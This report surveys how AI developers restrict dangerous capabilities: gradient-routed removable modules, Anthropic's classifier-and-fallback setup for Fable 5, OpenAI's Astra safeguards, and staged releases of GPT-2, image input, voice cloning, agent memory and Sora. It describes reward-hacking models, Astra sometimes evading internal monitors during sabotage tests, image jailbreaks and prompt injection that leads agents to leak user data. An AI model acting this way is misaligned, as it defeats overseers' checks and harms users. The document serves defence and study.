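Roland and colleagues designed their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), to produce good versions of both kinds. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic on the research. GRAM starts from a standard language model, in which each layer contains a block of neurons that processes every token. GRAM keeps this block as the *core* and adds a small *auxiliary module* beside it for each sensitive subject. In a model of 800 million parameters, the core block was 6,400 neurons wide and each module 640. The output of the combined block is:

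h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the block's input, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch with the value 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. If the modules cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, in that order, the settings (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) give a model with the virology module but not the other three. The developer can set a switch to 0 while the model is running, or permanently delete the module from the model file.

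During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts take part and which parts learn:

| Batch | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, sometimes with one random module | Every part in use |
| Virology text | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core and other shared weights some of the time |
| Unlabelled text | The core and all modules | Every part |

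The method has two adjustable probabilities. The first is how often a random module is turned on for a batch of general text. In the 800-million-parameter test this was 20%, which taught the model to handle general text whichever modules were on. The second is how often the shared weights learn from a batch on a sensitive subject, which was 50% in the test. Raising the second probability makes the full version better but the reduced version less safe, because more knowledge of the subject ends up in the shared weights, which the developer can't delete.

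Unlike a developer that filters the data for its only training run, one that uses GRAM also has a full version of the model to compare with the weakened one. It could run the same danger tests with a module on and off, then decide which version to release. It must still choose before pretraining which subjects get modules.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. The compute ratio compares a model with an ordinary one, the baseline, that trained on all the data:

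compute ratio = (training steps the baseline needed to reach the model's loss) ÷ (training steps in the baseline's full run)

Suppose that the baseline's loss on virology papers after s steps is 8 · s^(−0.1). When its run ends at 100,000 steps, its loss is 2.53. A version with the virology module off has a loss of 2.71. The baseline reached that loss after about 50,000 steps, so the version's compute ratio is 0.5.

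In this example, the loss is only 7% higher than the baseline's, yet the compute ratio has halved. Lowering the loss takes more compute as training goes on, so the second half of a run lowers it only slightly. A compute ratio of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the model has half the baseline's knowledge. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the developer wants to keep and as low as possible for those it wants to remove.

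### Comparison with separately filtered models

The small test used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics and models of 26 million parameters. Four of the topics had their own modules. For comparison, the researchers trained five filtered models, one on the 44 general topics alone and four on those topics plus one of the other four. They also applied MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over many tokens when given forbidden text.

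| Compute ratio | GRAM | Filtered models | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Special topics kept | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Special topics removed | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Special topics removed, after retraining | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

GRAM was within 0.02 of the filtered models on every measure. The ratios for removed topics are high because a model that has learned from other stories can predict much of a story about aliens. The model was given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home. With its alien module on, it introduced a small alien. With the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

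The 800-million-parameter test used real text, with 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total, for each of four sensitive subjects. The text for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics was mainly research papers. The fourth subject was Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM again performed about the same as the filtered models on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. With the virology module on, its compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. GRAM also withstood retraining about as well as the filtered models did.

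GRAM produced five versions with the computing power of one training run, whereas filtering would require five runs. Each of GRAM's four modules can be turned on or off independently, which allows 16 versions, and filtering would need 16 runs to match this. When the researchers turned on all four modules, the model did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four on.

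A simpler alternative to GRAM takes the same amount of compute to train. A developer trains one filtered model, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each sensitive subject. This did about as well as GRAM in the 800-million-parameter test, so most of the saving doesn't depend on gradient routing. But the adapters interfered with one another when several were active at once, and, like filtering, they work less well when labels are missing. With half the labels missing, the compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.85 with either filtering or adapters and 0.60 with GRAM. GRAM's ratio for general text was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 against 0.99.

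### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, the versions with a subject removed fell further behind the baseline in that subject. But they note that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A large model with a module turned off could therefore cross a capability threshold that a smaller full model does not.

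At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept, but probably not because of the model's size. For that run, the researchers had changed how they combined updates from different batches without readjusting how often the model saw the sensitive text. They also trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes.

The retraining test became easier to withstand as the models grew, because the imagined attacker always had the same half a million tokens from each removed subject, and could train on them up to 200 times. Those tokens equal about a fifth of the virology text used to train the smallest full model, but about 0.2% of the text used for the largest. Some of the larger models' apparent gain in resistance must come from this shrinking share.

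Roland and colleagues have not tested GRAM at frontier scale, and they don't know whether training after pretraining would preserve the separation or undo it. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

### Skills that are more than text

All these results measure how well a model predicts text. A low compute ratio on cybersecurity papers doesn't show that a model can no longer break into a computer, because the general programming and planning skills behind much hacking would be in the core.

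The nearest evidence on practical tasks concerns a different problem, cheating, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used routing after pretraining to remove this behavior. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on examples of long programming tasks. Half the examples involved cheating, and only a fifth of those had labels. After the researchers deleted the removable part, the model cheated on none of 99 new tasks, even when told to cheat. A model trained without any of the cheating examples cheated on about 30% of the new tasks when given the same instructions.

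This shows that routing can work in a larger model that acts over many steps, although Ward and colleagues trained only one model per method in that experiment. They removed a tendency, which is easier to isolate than a skill. Because they added the removable part to a finished model whose original weights stayed frozen, this kind of routing can keep a model from learning something new but can't remove what it learned in pretraining.

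### Subjects without clear boundaries

GRAM's advantage with missing labels may also be smaller in practice. The researchers removed half the labels without regard to content, so the labelled texts resembled the unlabelled ones. A real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous procedure described in everyday language. Absorption might fail for those texts, because the module would have learned from few similar ones. The Wikipedia experiment is more reassuring, since its labels came from a real classifier and some biology was scattered through articles on other subjects.

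Another way to avoid subject labels is to sort the text by source. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own combination of removable neurons. Turning off an article's neurons removed most facts found only in that article and kept facts it shared with others. This suits a publisher's request to withdraw an article. For dangerous knowledge it could be a drawback, because a fact that appears in several sources would survive the removal of any one of them.

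Even with perfect labels, the boundaries between subjects would be unclear. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested how much overlap between subjects matters. They trained six models on the same Wikipedia text and varied the share of training steps that used Selective Gradient Masking, from none to all, so that the models separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. They then left the removable weights in place and applied ordinary unlearning. For the same loss of biology knowledge, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separated one with two of the unlearning methods, and about three-quarters as much with the third method.

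Training can therefore reduce the overlap, but performance still fell more in subjects close to biology than in distant ones. Where dangerous work relies on ordinary science, Cloud and colleagues suggest that routing could in principle isolate narrower knowledge than a filter can. Someone would still have to decide which knowledge to isolate, and Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate the dangerous part of some abilities cleanly.

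## Refusal training, blocking classifiers and fallback to a weaker model

A developer that can't separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge inside a model can still limit who can use the dangerous knowledge. It can run the same unaltered weights as two products, one for the public with safeguards and one for vetted users with fewer. Anthropic did this on 9 June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

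### One set of weights, two products

Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, only selected partners could use a Mythos-class model. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has barriers around cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The partners in Project Glasswing received Mythos 5, which is the same model without the cybersecurity barriers. Anthropic also planned a third configuration for a few biology researchers, without the biology and chemistry barriers but with the cybersecurity ones. None of these configurations required another training run.

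Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so they also share the refusals learned in training. Training strict enough to protect the public would also hinder partners who need the model to write exploits. The extra restrictions on Fable 5 must therefore come from the service around it, mainly from classifiers. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the cyber safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

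### How Fable 5 handles a request

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a flaw in a browser. As the model processes the request, a small classifier called a probe checks the model's activations, its internal activity, for patterns it has been trained to recognise. The probe needs little extra compute because the model has to compute the activations anyway, so Anthropic can use it to screen all traffic. If the probe flags the conversation, the service passes it to a second classifier, a separate language model trained for this job. The two results together determine whether the service blocks the conversation.

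The second classifier checks only what the probe flags, so it can't catch an attack the probe missed. It therefore makes sense for the probe to flag too much and for the second classifier to clear the false alarms.

Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, variations on those examples that resembled the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and attacks generated by automated systems that search for ways past the safeguards. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, since these make widespread abuse possible. The classifiers can intervene partway through such a task. On ExploitBench, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average.

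What happens after a block depends on how the user reached the model:

- In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, the request goes automatically to the most recent Claude Opus model, which at launch was Opus 4.8. The app tells the user which model answered.
- In the API, the service refuses the request and returns a category of reason. The customer's software can then try again or choose another model. Customers can also opt in to automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers, and the response then records the switch.
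- In some other interfaces, the fallback is automatic and customers can't turn it off.

Leaving the choice to API customers is sensible, because software built around one model may go wrong if another takes its place.

Requests passed to the fallback model, Opus 4.8, may still go unanswered, because it has its own refusal training and a narrow classifier for chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic applies to all its recent frontier models. For cybersecurity work that could serve attack or defence, Anthropic recommends using Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program, which vets users.

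If the classifiers work, the public gets no more help on a flagged subject than the fallback model can give. That limit rises whenever Anthropic releases a better Opus model. By August, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5. Opus 5.5, released in September, matched Mythos 5.1 on hacking tests. If Anthropic sends flagged cyber requests to Opus 5.5, switching models no longer reduces the underlying hacking ability, and the protection depends on Opus 5.5's own classifiers.

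### The four categories of cyber use

A government order had taken Fable 5 offline. After the model returned to service in July, Anthropic published the categories its cyber classifiers are trained to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, evading antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
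| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving from one machine to another inside a network, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
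| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders, although defenders do some of them too. High-risk uses are part of a security professional's daily work. A legitimate test of a company's network may look exactly like a break-in. The difference is whether the company authorised it, which a classifier usually can't determine from the conversation.

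Whether flaw-finding is categorized as high-risk or low-risk depends on what other models can do. As competitors improve, more of it moves into the low-risk category, even if Fable 5 stays the same. The distinction is also hard for a classifier to apply, because it may be unclear how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to allow only requests that look very clearly safe. This means blocking some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the "safety margin". The margin overlaps heavily with low-risk dual use and includes some benign work. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

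The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the boundary, so the user gets answers that Anthropic blocked as a precaution and that would be of little help in an attack. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor in this sense.

Because attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms makes a classifier flag far more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. Out of 10,000 requests, it would flag about 100 harmless ones and one attack. If a wider safety margin raised the rate of false alarms to 3%, it would flag about 300 harmless requests for each attack.

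### Over-blocking

In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. The company considered Fable 5's performance in the other sessions effectively the same as Mythos 5's. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected unnecessary fallbacks to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

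People who do technical work can encounter fallback much more often than the 5% average. Terminal-Bench tests programming and other tasks that a model does by typing commands. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card, reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through 20.9% of its trials on this test. Fable 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos 5 as a result.

Fixing a safeguard can increase over-blocking. In June, researchers at Amazon reported a way to make Fable 5 find software flaws that it should have declined to look for. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique and acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

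Biology users lost the most access, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its older classifier covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer sure this was enough. One reason was a test in which Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus was a simple one that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models on this task without specific training for it, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

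Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples of how hard it is to separate good uses from bad ones. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users with no interest in biology.

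On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the classifier with one that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. To make it, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what to allow and block, and described harmless uses in more detail. It then asked a range of experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and help doctors and nurses with clinical work. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Anthropic did not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

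The 85% figure counts all biology fallbacks, including those Anthropic wanted, so it does not measure the classifier's accuracy. Anthropic is less precise about dangerous requests. It says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

The safeguards also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic from business customers, to be stored for 30 days. The stored data can reveal attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier that checks a single conversation might miss. It also helps Anthropic find false alarms. The company has promised not to train models on the data.

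### GPT-6 Astra's safeguards

OpenAI combined three similar layers for GPT-6 Astra. The first is the model's own refusals, and the second is classifiers in the service, including some that read activations. In the third, OpenAI looks for signs of abuse after the conversation and acts against the people responsible. OpenAI had concentrated on the service classifiers for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but put more work into refusal training for Astra.

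On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. A persistent attacker could still succeed. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, eight attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, however, and the refusal rate does not measure the protection added by the service's other layers, which have more to detect when someone tries eight jailbreaks.

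OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can make the model's refusals more cautious without changing its weights. It uses this setting for accounts it considers higher-risk, and Astra then declines a broader range of requests that could serve attack or defence. For high-risk users, the monitoring systems also consider more context, which can expose an attack that looks harmless in any single conversation.

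Another set of classifiers guards against harmful actions that no user has requested. They check Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and stop the task if they find any. OpenAI applies this monitoring whenever outside users run Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power. The user may be able to review a paused action in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming product, but in the API the task simply stops. However, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

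OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did. However, it expected the full set of safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. Its launch announcements include no figure for interrupted work comparable to Anthropic's 5%.

### Hidden weakening of answers

Besides weapons and hacking, Fable 5's classifiers cover distillation by outsiders and frontier AI development. The latter includes building pretraining software, linking large numbers of machines for a training run, and designing AI chips. At launch, Anthropic treated requests about frontier AI development differently from all the others. Fable 5 would still answer them, but the service would make its answers worse without telling the user.

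*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card passage, which lists three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the service adds to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, such as a LoRA adapter, to change how the model responds. Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

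Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers that might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical barrier would also affect people who ignored the terms. If the barrier is a visible block, a determined user can see which requests set off the classifier and rephrase them until one gets through. Quietly weakening the answer reveals much less, so the developer can use a narrower classifier that affects fewer people.

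Protests began within hours of the launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several critics. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to be underhandedly denied access to the best models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to justify monopolies.

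The secrecy caused problems even for people Anthropic did not want to restrict. A user who got a poor answer about AI development could not tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or the safeguard had weakened the answer. Users therefore could not report false alarms, and anyone testing Fable 5's research ability might have measured the effect of the hidden safeguard instead.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He thought the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the policy would hold back the use of AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The policy's stated scope was limited to the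 development of frontier language models, but a classifier that made mistakes could still have affected medical researchers, who would have had no way to find out.

The day after the launch, Anthropic dropped the secrecy and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason for refusing them. Anthropic revised the system card to match on 11 June. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

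Anthropic kept the restriction for two reasons, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It cited its ban on building competing systems, which it called standard in the industry, and national security, because it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their AI chips. Willison welcomed the notices but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals. The change also did not address Howard's objection, since Anthropic could still use the full model for work that it limited for others.

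### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic kept the same arrangement for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it released on 1 September with identical weights. The main change was that every Fable user could now look for flaws in source code. Anthropic widened the safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Even so, the classifiers flagged fewer uses that Anthropic meant to allow than they had when Fable 5 launched, and ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* puts the reduction at 60%. A wider margin can produce fewer false positives if the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

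The biology safeguards stayed the same, but approved life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.1 with looser ones. Anthropic also offers all its Enterprise customers Claude Security, a product that uses the full Mythos 5.1 model to scan their code for flaws and suggest repairs for a person to review. This gives them some of the model's skill at defence without direct access to it.

ITPro reports that Anthropic planned a system to store the data needed for safeguards in cloud infrastructure controlled by the customer. This would let business customers avoid having Anthropic keep their data.

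The two products still shared an underlying model in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 kept strong cyber and biology safeguards. Anthropic had expanded the programs that let organisations working on security or biomedical research apply for Mythos 5.2.

### The capability that remains in the weights

All these safeguards leave the dangerous capability in the weights, so anyone who stole Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged in June that a highly sophisticated, well-funded state attacker that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe such attackers were prioritizing this.

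A public release may also make the weights easier to steal. Anthropic offers Fable 5 on its own platform and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Serving the public probably requires copies of the weights on many more machines than serving a few partners would, and every copy contains the full model. If Anthropic had released a version weakened in the weights themselves, it could have kept the full weights on fewer machines.

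## Holding back sizes, modalities and features at launch

A developer can withhold some capabilities from everyone instead of screening every request, as classifiers and fallback require. It can publish only a smaller size of the model, accept text but not images, or launch an agent without one of its tools. This also deprives harmless users of those capabilities.

Releasing a smaller model is a weight-level reduction, but a smaller model tends to be worse at everything, not just at dangerous tasks. Withholding a tool or modality (a kind of input or output, such as images or speech) is usually a service-level restriction, because the underlying model can often still use it.

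### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company withheld the full model, which had about 1.5 billion parameters, because it was worried about malicious uses (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It released a version about a twelfth of that size instead. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the misuses OpenAI had in mind were fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media.

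OpenAI released the other three sizes over the next nine months. It planned to use what it learned from each size to decide about releasing the next. It also wanted to give researchers time to prepare defences, and the public time to become more sceptical of what they read. Meanwhile, four universities and research institutes studied the models, including the unreleased ones, under legal agreements. The standard agreement required a progress update every four weeks and let OpenAI block a publication on safety grounds.

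One of these partners, Cornell University, asked people to rate how credible they found text from three of the model sizes. OpenAI published the scores with the final release.

| Parameters | Release in 2019 | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | – |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

The last step doubled the model's size but added only 0.19 points, which made OpenAI more willing to take it. OpenAI could have gotten this result without a staged release, since Cornell could test models that the public did not have. The public releases also provided evidence of how people used the smaller models. OpenAI watched online forums and found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical skill, but no sign that anyone had acted on it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this method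 would probably miss skilled groups, such as those working for governments.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had written in August that a practical detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. It released the full model without reaching that accuracy.

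### Outsiders rebuild the full model

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One replicator, Connor Leahy, was an undergraduate in Munich with no funding. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he promised to publish a full-size version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind after talking to researchers.

Two master's students at Brown University published a full-size version of GPT-2 in August, about six months after OpenAI's announcement and three months before OpenAI released its own. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the code of a similar model called GROVER and rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google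 provided computing power. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. The students argued that secrecy offered little protection because so many people could replicate the model, and that large language models were the best tools for countering machine-written text.

The replication also gave others better materials. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that the students' dataset was still getting nearly 500,000 downloads a month in 2023. By 2024, anyone could train a model like the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024).

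Some developers did cooperate. The GROVER team held back its largest models, and AI21 released a text generator only in a size that matched what was already public. But it took only one group to make a model comparable to the full GPT-2 public. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released a smaller version. OpenAI still kept to its schedule after other developers released larger models, because it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

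Many academics had thought from the start that holding back GPT-2 was unnecessary. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that researchers in language processing reacted mostly negatively because they considered the model nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. The lack of visible misuse doesn't settle the argument, since it could mean either that the delay helped people prepare or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

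A leak can also end a staged release early. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Sharing a withheld model with more testers makes a leak more likely. It also gives the developer power over those testers, who may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. To counter this, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access.

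### Image input and faces

GPT-4 could accept images when OpenAI announced it in March 2023, but the public could not use this feature for about six months. *How GPT-4 is helping the blind to see* (Truly, 2023) reports that the first outside user was Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) states that the company finished training the model in 2022. The Be My Eyes test grew from nearly 200 people to 16,000 before the general release in September 2023, and more than a thousand other testers used image input over three months.

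OpenAI was concerned that people would use the model to identify strangers, work out where someone was, or solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. Images also allowed a new kind of jailbreak, in which a user submits a forbidden request as a picture to get past text-only filters. OpenAI trained the model on such examples and added a tool that extracts text from images so that its filters can check it. In an internal test, the model and its refusal system together refused every forbidden request submitted as a screenshot.

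OpenAI kept the restriction on faces after general release. It trained the model to refuse to identify people in photographs, and the model refused more than 98% of the time in internal tests. During the trial, the app sometimes blurred faces or left them out of its descriptions, which Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) called frustrating and disappointing for its users. They wanted to know what a sighted person sees at a glance, including what their own families looked like. OpenAI responded by working on a way for the app to describe faces without naming anyone.

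The restriction probably did little to stop someone determined to identify a stranger. The Decoder pointed out that GPT-4 could recognise only people with many pictures online, while specialised services such as Clearview AI and PimEyes could match faces from fine details.

### Copied voices

Voice Engine, which OpenAI developed in late 2022, can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the company first used it only with voices from professional actors. Voice Engine powered ChatGPT's Voice Mode from September 2023 and a text-to-speech service with six preset voices from November. Users got natural-sounding speech but could not upload a recording of someone else.

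In March 2024, OpenAI let a small group of partners create custom voices but decided against a wide release. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) cited the risk of impersonation, especially in an election year. It said that any service offering such technology broadly should verify that the original speaker knowingly agreed and should refuse to create voices too similar to those of prominent people.

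OpenAI has since relaxed the restriction without ending it. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access in December 2025, but only for eligible customers. That limit still applied in October 2026, more than two and a half years after the preview. OpenAI requires the speaker to record a fixed sentence of consent, and its system rejects a sample whose voice does not match that recording. By October 2026, however, any API customer could create a voice from a written description, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice". This requires no recording of a real person, though OpenAI forbids customers from describing a named one.

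When OpenAI announced the Voice Engine preview, fraudsters had already used fake voices to impersonate President Biden in automated calls and to persuade parents that their children were in trouble, according to GZERO Media. OpenAI could avoid adding to the problem and draw attention to it, but it could not stop others from offering voice cloning.

GPT-4o, released in 2024, generates speech itself, so the ability to imitate voices is in the same network that holds the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally copied the user's voice. OpenAI trained the model to speak only in preset voices. It also added a classifier that compares the model's speech with the chosen voice in real time and stops the output if they differ. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms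 in English were false. The model can therefore still produce other voices, and OpenAI relies on the classifier to keep them out of the product.

### An agent without memory

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched on 17 July 2025, can browse the web, run code and read a user's email and files. OpenAI launched it without ChatGPT's memory, which stores information from a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) attributes this decision to the risk of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. The instructions might tell the agent to send the user's private information to the attacker. Without access to the memory, the agent can't reveal what is in it, even if it follows those instructions.

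OpenAI also limited internet access from the terminal the agent uses to run code. The terminal could download images and certain datasets but could not send arbitrary data to other computers.

OpenAI had good reason not to rely on training alone. In one set of simulated attacks, the model resisted 78% of attempts to extract information already in the conversation. It resisted 67% of attacks that required it to fetch the information first. OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, did slightly better on both tests when running on the o3 model. These figures exclude ChatGPT agent's other defences, such as automated monitors and requests for the user's confirmation.

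Removing memory closed off only one source of private information. An attacker could still try to get data from a connected mailbox or a website where the user had logged in. The agent could do much less without these connections. OpenAI kept them and relied on the other defences to protect them.

OpenAI set no date or condition for restoring memory or loosening the limits on the terminal, and wrote only that it might revisit these restrictions. In a later post about Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, OpenAI still described prompt injection as an open challenge. Without a complete solution, restoring memory would depend on how much risk the company was willing to accept.

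### Real people in generated videos

When OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024, it limited uploads of images of people. It said it planned to extend the feature to more users as it improved its protection against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people.

Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025. It was more realistic and launched with tight limits. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), users could not upload videos or photorealistic pictures of people, or request videos of public figures. The exception was a feature called cameo that let people add their own likeness and control its use. eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora* reported that OpenAI later let users create reusable characters from pets and objects, but not from real people.

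The ban on photos lasted less than six months. By 23 March 2026, users could upload a photo of friends or family if they stated that everyone in it had agreed, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). This check was weaker than cameo's, because OpenAI relied on the uploader's word for other people's consent. To compensate, it applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos and added watermarks when users shared them. It continued to block public figures who had not opted in.

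OpenAI attributed the change to stronger safeguards. BestHub's *Sora Now Allows Real‑Person Photo Uploads for Video Generation*, a post on a technology site, linked it to competition from ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0, though both explanations could be true. The post reports that the filters rejected most of the photos its author tried. OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April, about a month after describing the new rule, so there was little time to see how well the rule worked.

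### Legal, technical and commercial reasons

Users can't tell from a missing feature why a company left it out. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its forthcoming multimodal Llama models in the European Union, because it considered the regulation there unpredictable. That September, it published the weights of Llama models that could interpret images, under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU. They could still use the text-only models released alongside. Meta's reason was legal, since it would not have published the weights elsewhere if it had considered image input too dangerous.

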